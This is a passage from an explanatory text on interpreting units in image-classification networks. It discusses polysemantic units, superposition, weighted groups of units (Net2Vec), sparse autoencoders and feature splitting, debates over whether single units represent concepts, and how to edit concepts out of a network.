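About 31% of the units were therefore polysemantic. This figure is rough because a search for ten concepts may add an unrelated one for a tiny gain in IoU, and someone else might have seen a shared feature where Mu and Andreas did not. Still, the true share is probably not close to zero.

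Mixed units can produce errors that a single label would not predict. One unit that raises the score for the scene class "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other scene networks didn't make this error on the same picture, so the mixture seems to be a quirk of the network they studied. The unit for water that isn't blue supports the class "swimming hole". Turning the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in several networks, which suggests a bias in the training photographs.

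#### Why units mix concepts

Olah and colleagues attribute polysemantic units to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many units, presumably to fit in more features than it has units. A layer with 256 units could then represent more than 256 features, as long as few of them appear at once. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

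Superposition isn't the only possible reason a unit mixes features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against equating the two. In the rotation experiment, the layer has exactly as many features after rotation as before, but each new unit mixes many of them. Finding a mixed unit in a trained network therefore isn't enough to tell whether the layer has more features than units.

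*PURE* (2024) describes a way to separate the meanings of a mixed unit after training. It assumes that each meaning has its own circuit, a set of connections from earlier layers. For each top image, the method traces backwards to find which earlier units produced the response, then splits the mixed unit into "virtual" units with one circuit each. It split one unit that responded to both hairy dogs and mazes into a dog unit and a maze unit. The same procedure might show whether a general lamp unit has separate circuits for desk lamps and ceiling lamps or one circuit for both.

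Mixed units also distort the number of units counted for each object class. In Network Dissection, a unit that responds to both horses and dogs is counted only for the animal it matches better.

### Weighted groups of units

If several units share an object class, it makes sense to interpret them together. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, let an algorithm choose the group. For every concept in Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, it learns one weight per unit. It then predicts the object's outline from the units that are active at each position:

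$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x) > T_k\big]\Big)$$

*A_k*(*x*) is the activation map of unit *k*, and *T_k* is the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of positions. The term in square brackets is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the program marks the position if that number is above one half, which happens when the sum is positive.

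If all six lamp units get positive weights, one active unit is enough to mark a position as "lamp", so the group detects every type of lamp that any member detects. Negative weights can remove errors. If a lamp unit also responds to white vases, a vase unit with a larger negative weight cancels the false alarm.

Fong and Vedaldi compared each group of units with the best single unit for the same concept, mostly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In the last convolutional layer, groups with learned weights did at least as well as the best unit for 75.7% of concepts at outlining the object, and for 88.1% at recognising whether an image contained the concept. They also tested VGG-16 and GoogLeNet networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365. In the networks trained with labels, groups with learned weights scored about two to four times as high as single units. This presumably refers to outlines,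 because recognition accuracy is 50% by chance and can't rise fourfold from there.

Part of that gain probably comes from the threshold. In the earlier example, where buildings cover 10% of all pixels, the threshold limits a building unit's IoU to 0.05. Sixteen such units that never overlap could cover 8% of the pixels and together reach an IoU of up to 0.8, even if they all respond to the same sort of building in different places. The recognition task uses each unit's average output without a threshold, so it has no such limit, and its results are better evidence that groups carry more information than single units.

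The outlines also came only from photographs that contain the concept, so a lamp group would not score lower for marking many pixels in photographs without lamps. The results therefore address the misses that Gale and colleagues found in single units more than the false alarms.

#### How many units a group needs

Fong and Vedaldi varied group size by keeping only the units with the largest weights and learning new weights for them. Outlines were best with 16 of the 256 units for objects, 8 for materials and object parts, and 128 for colours. For most kinds of concept, recognition improved as units were added, up to about 50. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-unit version as one of its standard comparisons.

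Sixteen is not an estimate of how many units a class has. A group for "lamp" can include a unit for bedside tables, because lamps often stand on them, or a negatively weighted unit for windows. It can also leave out a lamp unit that adds nothing because it nearly duplicates another.

For 82% of the concepts with outlines, the units that matched the concept better alone also tended to get larger weights in the group. Fong and Vedaldi therefore suggest measuring a unit's share in a concept as its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring signs. A lamp unit might have a share of 20% in "lamp" and 3% in "bed", which is more informative than labelling the unit only "lamp".

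Groups for different concepts also share units. Unit 66 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it could help represent all three. A few units were the best match for dozens of concepts, while many were not the best match for any.

There is also some evidence that one unit covers only part of a class. For dogs and trains, the best single unit had an IoU of exactly 0 on many photographs that contained the object, often because its activation didn't exceed the threshold at any position. This would happen if different units detected different types of dog, or if the unit responded weakly to dogs that were small or partly hidden. The weighted groups did better on these photographs, but Fong and Vedaldi didn't sort the photographs by type of dog.

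Groups of units with learned weights did worse than a single unit mainly for rare concepts and very small objects. Of the 133 concepts for which the group did worse at recognition, 103 had 20 or fewer training examples. Learning separate groups for paper lanterns and chandeliers would run into this problem, since each narrower label has fewer training photographs.

A single set of weights for "lamp" also doesn't show any divisions within the class. The 2023 study of local concept embeddings instead fits vectors to a concept in individual images, then examines how those vectors are distributed. If a network represents desk lamps and ceiling lamps as distinct subtypes, their vectors should form separate clusters, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which units belong together.

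### Directions learned by a second network

*Net2Vec* needs labelled outlines, and linear probes also need labels. As *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* describes, a probe is a classifier trained on a layer's outputs to detect a concept, and researchers often interpret its weights as the direction in which the network represents that concept. The number of lamp directions then depends on the labels. Training a single probe for "lamp" gives one direction, while training probes for six types of lamp gives six.

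A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the outputs of a layer as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It has an encoder, which computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder, which reconstructs the layer's outputs from those strengths:

$$f = \max(0,\; W a + b), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

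Here *a* holds the unit outputs at one position, *W* and *b* are learned weights and constants, *f_i* is the strength of feature *i*, and *d_i* is its direction, which has length 1. The decoder may also add a constant, left out here. The number of features, *m*, is called the dictionary size, and is usually much larger than the number of units. In a common version, training minimises

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

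The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and a larger λ makes the code sparser. Another version keeps only the *k* strongest features, as in the 2025 study of InceptionV1 that found features for dog breeds and animal poses.

Dreyer and colleagues cite redundant and polysemantic units as a reason for this interest in directions, which they say might be less prone to both problems. If a polysemantic unit takes part in a horse feature and a dog feature, the autoencoder can learn a separate direction for each. It is harder to tell whether directions are less redundant than units, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.

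#### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. For example, a small dictionary might have a single feature for lamps, while a larger one might have separate features for desk lamps and ceiling lamps. This follows from the loss that training minimises.

Suppose desk lamps produce the pattern *u* and ceiling lamps the pattern *v*, both of length 1, with *u*·*v* = 0.62. The unit vector halfway between them has a dot product of 0.9 with each. Beds, rugs and vases each produce a pattern of length 1 that has a dot product of 0 with the other two and with both lamp patterns. Let λ be 0.2.

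If *p* is the product of a pattern with the closest feature direction, the best strength for that feature is *p* − 0.1, and the remaining loss is

$$L = 1 - (p - 0.1)^2$$

A bed with its own feature (*p* = 1) has a loss of 0.19. A lamp has a loss of 0.36 if both types share the halfway feature (*p* = 0.9) and 0.19 if its type has its own. An object without any feature has a loss of 1. Splitting the shared feature therefore always lowers the loss for lamps, but in a small dictionary the space may be better used for other features.

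The table compares the total loss with one lamp feature and with two, for a hypothetical sample of 400 beds, 150 desk lamps, 150 ceiling lamps, 80 rugs and 40 vases.

| Dictionary size | One lamp feature | Two lamp features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 239 (bed, lamp, rug) | 253 (bed, desk lamp, ceiling lamp) |
| 4 | 207 (bed, lamp, rug, vase) | 188 (bed, desk lamp, ceiling lamp, rug) |

With three features, it is better to keep one for all lamps and use the third for rugs. When a fourth is available, splitting the lamp feature is better than adding one for vases. The scene network and its outputs are the same in both rows, so the number of lamp features changes only because the dictionary grew.

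Whether lamps split into several features depends on the network as well as on dictionary size. If desk lamps and ceiling lamps produced identical patterns, splitting them would gain nothing at any size. A split therefore reflects a real difference in the network's outputs, while the dictionary determines which differences are large and common enough to get their own feature. Lamps also vary continuously in shape and size, so a larger dictionary could keep dividing them, and the number of lamp features may never settle.

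The six lamp units of Places-CNN are different, because researchers studying the trained network can't change how many units it has. But the network's designers chose the width of the layer, and widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer changed the number of detectors. A count of units therefore describes one network and doesn't establish how many types of lamp there are to find.

The example suggests training autoencoders of several sizes on the same pool5 outputs from a real scene network and recording which lamp photographs activate each lamp feature. If the divisions between the six units reappear over a wide range of sizes, they probably reflect important structure in the layer. If each size divides the lamps differently, the six units may be just one of many ways to divide them.

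### What it takes to represent a concept

Whether a lamp unit represents lamps depends partly on what "represent" means. Freiesleben proposes that a part of a model represents a concept if it both is active when the concept is present (co-activation) and, when removed or changed, removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). He thinks networks learn some human concepts but that the evidence for single units representing them is very weak.

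On co-activation, he notes that even the best examples in the 2017 Network Dissection paper have an IoU of only about 30%, that the 4% cut-off is surprisingly low, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The 0.5% threshold keeps IoU low for large objects, so the low scores are weaker evidence for his view than they look. The false alarms that Gale and colleagues found are stronger evidence.

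On functional role, he points out that removing a unit lowered accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would probably make it only slightly worse at recognising airplanes. This doesn't follow, because if the units can replace each other, removing all of them may do a lot of harm even though removing one does little. The ski resort results show that removing a group of units can severely reduce accuracy, although those units responded to different objects.

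A scene network has no output for lamps, so a reasonable version of this condition would be that removing the lamp units lowers the scores of scene classes for which lamps are evidence, and does so mainly in photographs with lamps.

Olah and colleagues are more favourable to interpreting single units. After studying neurons for what they describe as thousands of hours, they believe that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. They define features as directions and say that it is often, but not always, most helpful to talk about individual neurons. This is a milder claim than Freiesleben suggests by presenting them as perhaps the strongest proponents of concepts in single units.

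They also offer evidence on the function of the curve units in InceptionV1. They examined how later units use the outputs, for example to build circles and spirals. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it works, and the result closely imitated the original units. This evidence goes well beyond co-activation, but it concerns simple features in an early layer, and some of their methods take much more work for a unit that detects dog heads.

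The philosopher Tim Räz takes a position between the two. According to Freiesleben, Räz (2023) finds that Network Dissection, activation maximization and a probe-based method provide compelling evidence for concepts in single units, but he wants researchers to develop more methods and combine several. He also sees a problem with defining concepts by example images, because the images may have something else in common. If basketballs are the only orange things in the set, a direction for "basketball" might be a direction for "orange" instead.

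The disagreement narrows when several units share a class. Freiesleben's definition allows a part of a model to be a composition of smaller parts, so six lamp units could together represent "lamp" even if none of them does so alone. One of the six could also represent "desk lamp". He objects to the claim that one unit stands for one human concept. Olah and colleagues don't need that claim, since their curve units come in families, and only a whole family covers all orientations. The remaining dispute is empirical, mainly about whether object units in late layers would pass the functional tests that the curve units passed.

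### Consequences for labelling, counting and editing

A unit's label should come with the information needed to judge it. "Lamp, IoU 0.06, strongest 0.5% of outputs" is much more informative than "lamp", and adding the second-best concept would often show that a unit responds to more than one concept. When several units get the same label, it helps to list them together and say whether anyone has checked that they respond to different photographs.

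The number of units found for an object class should be reported with the method used to count them. In the ResNet that Mu and Andreas studied, the number of bed units depends on how many concepts a label may contain. For a sparse autoencoder, the count should be reported with the dictionary size and sparsity setting, preferably for several dictionary sizes.

The choice between single units, groups and directions matters most for editing, where someone tries to remove a concept from a network. Setting one of the six lamp units to zero leaves the other five in place. Setting all six to zero also removes their responses to anything else. Similarly, zeroing a unit that responds to both dogs and horses removes both responses.

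Removing a direction avoids some of this side damage but can leave part of the concept behind. The usual method subtracts the part of the outputs that lies along the direction *d*:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot d)\, d$$

In the lamp example, suppose *d* is the shared lamp feature. A desk lamp's pattern has a dot product of 0.9 with *d*, so the edit leaves a pattern of length √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44. A ceiling lamp is left with a pattern of the same length pointing the opposite way. The difference between the two patterns is now larger relative to their length, and retraining could teach later layers to use what remains.

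To remove lamps completely, the edit has to cover both directions, and if there are six types of lamp, it may have to cover six. A feature that seems to capture a concept in a small dictionary can therefore be too coarse a target. Testing the edited network on each type of lamp separately would reveal this problem, which an average over all lamps could hide if the edit barely affected a rare type.
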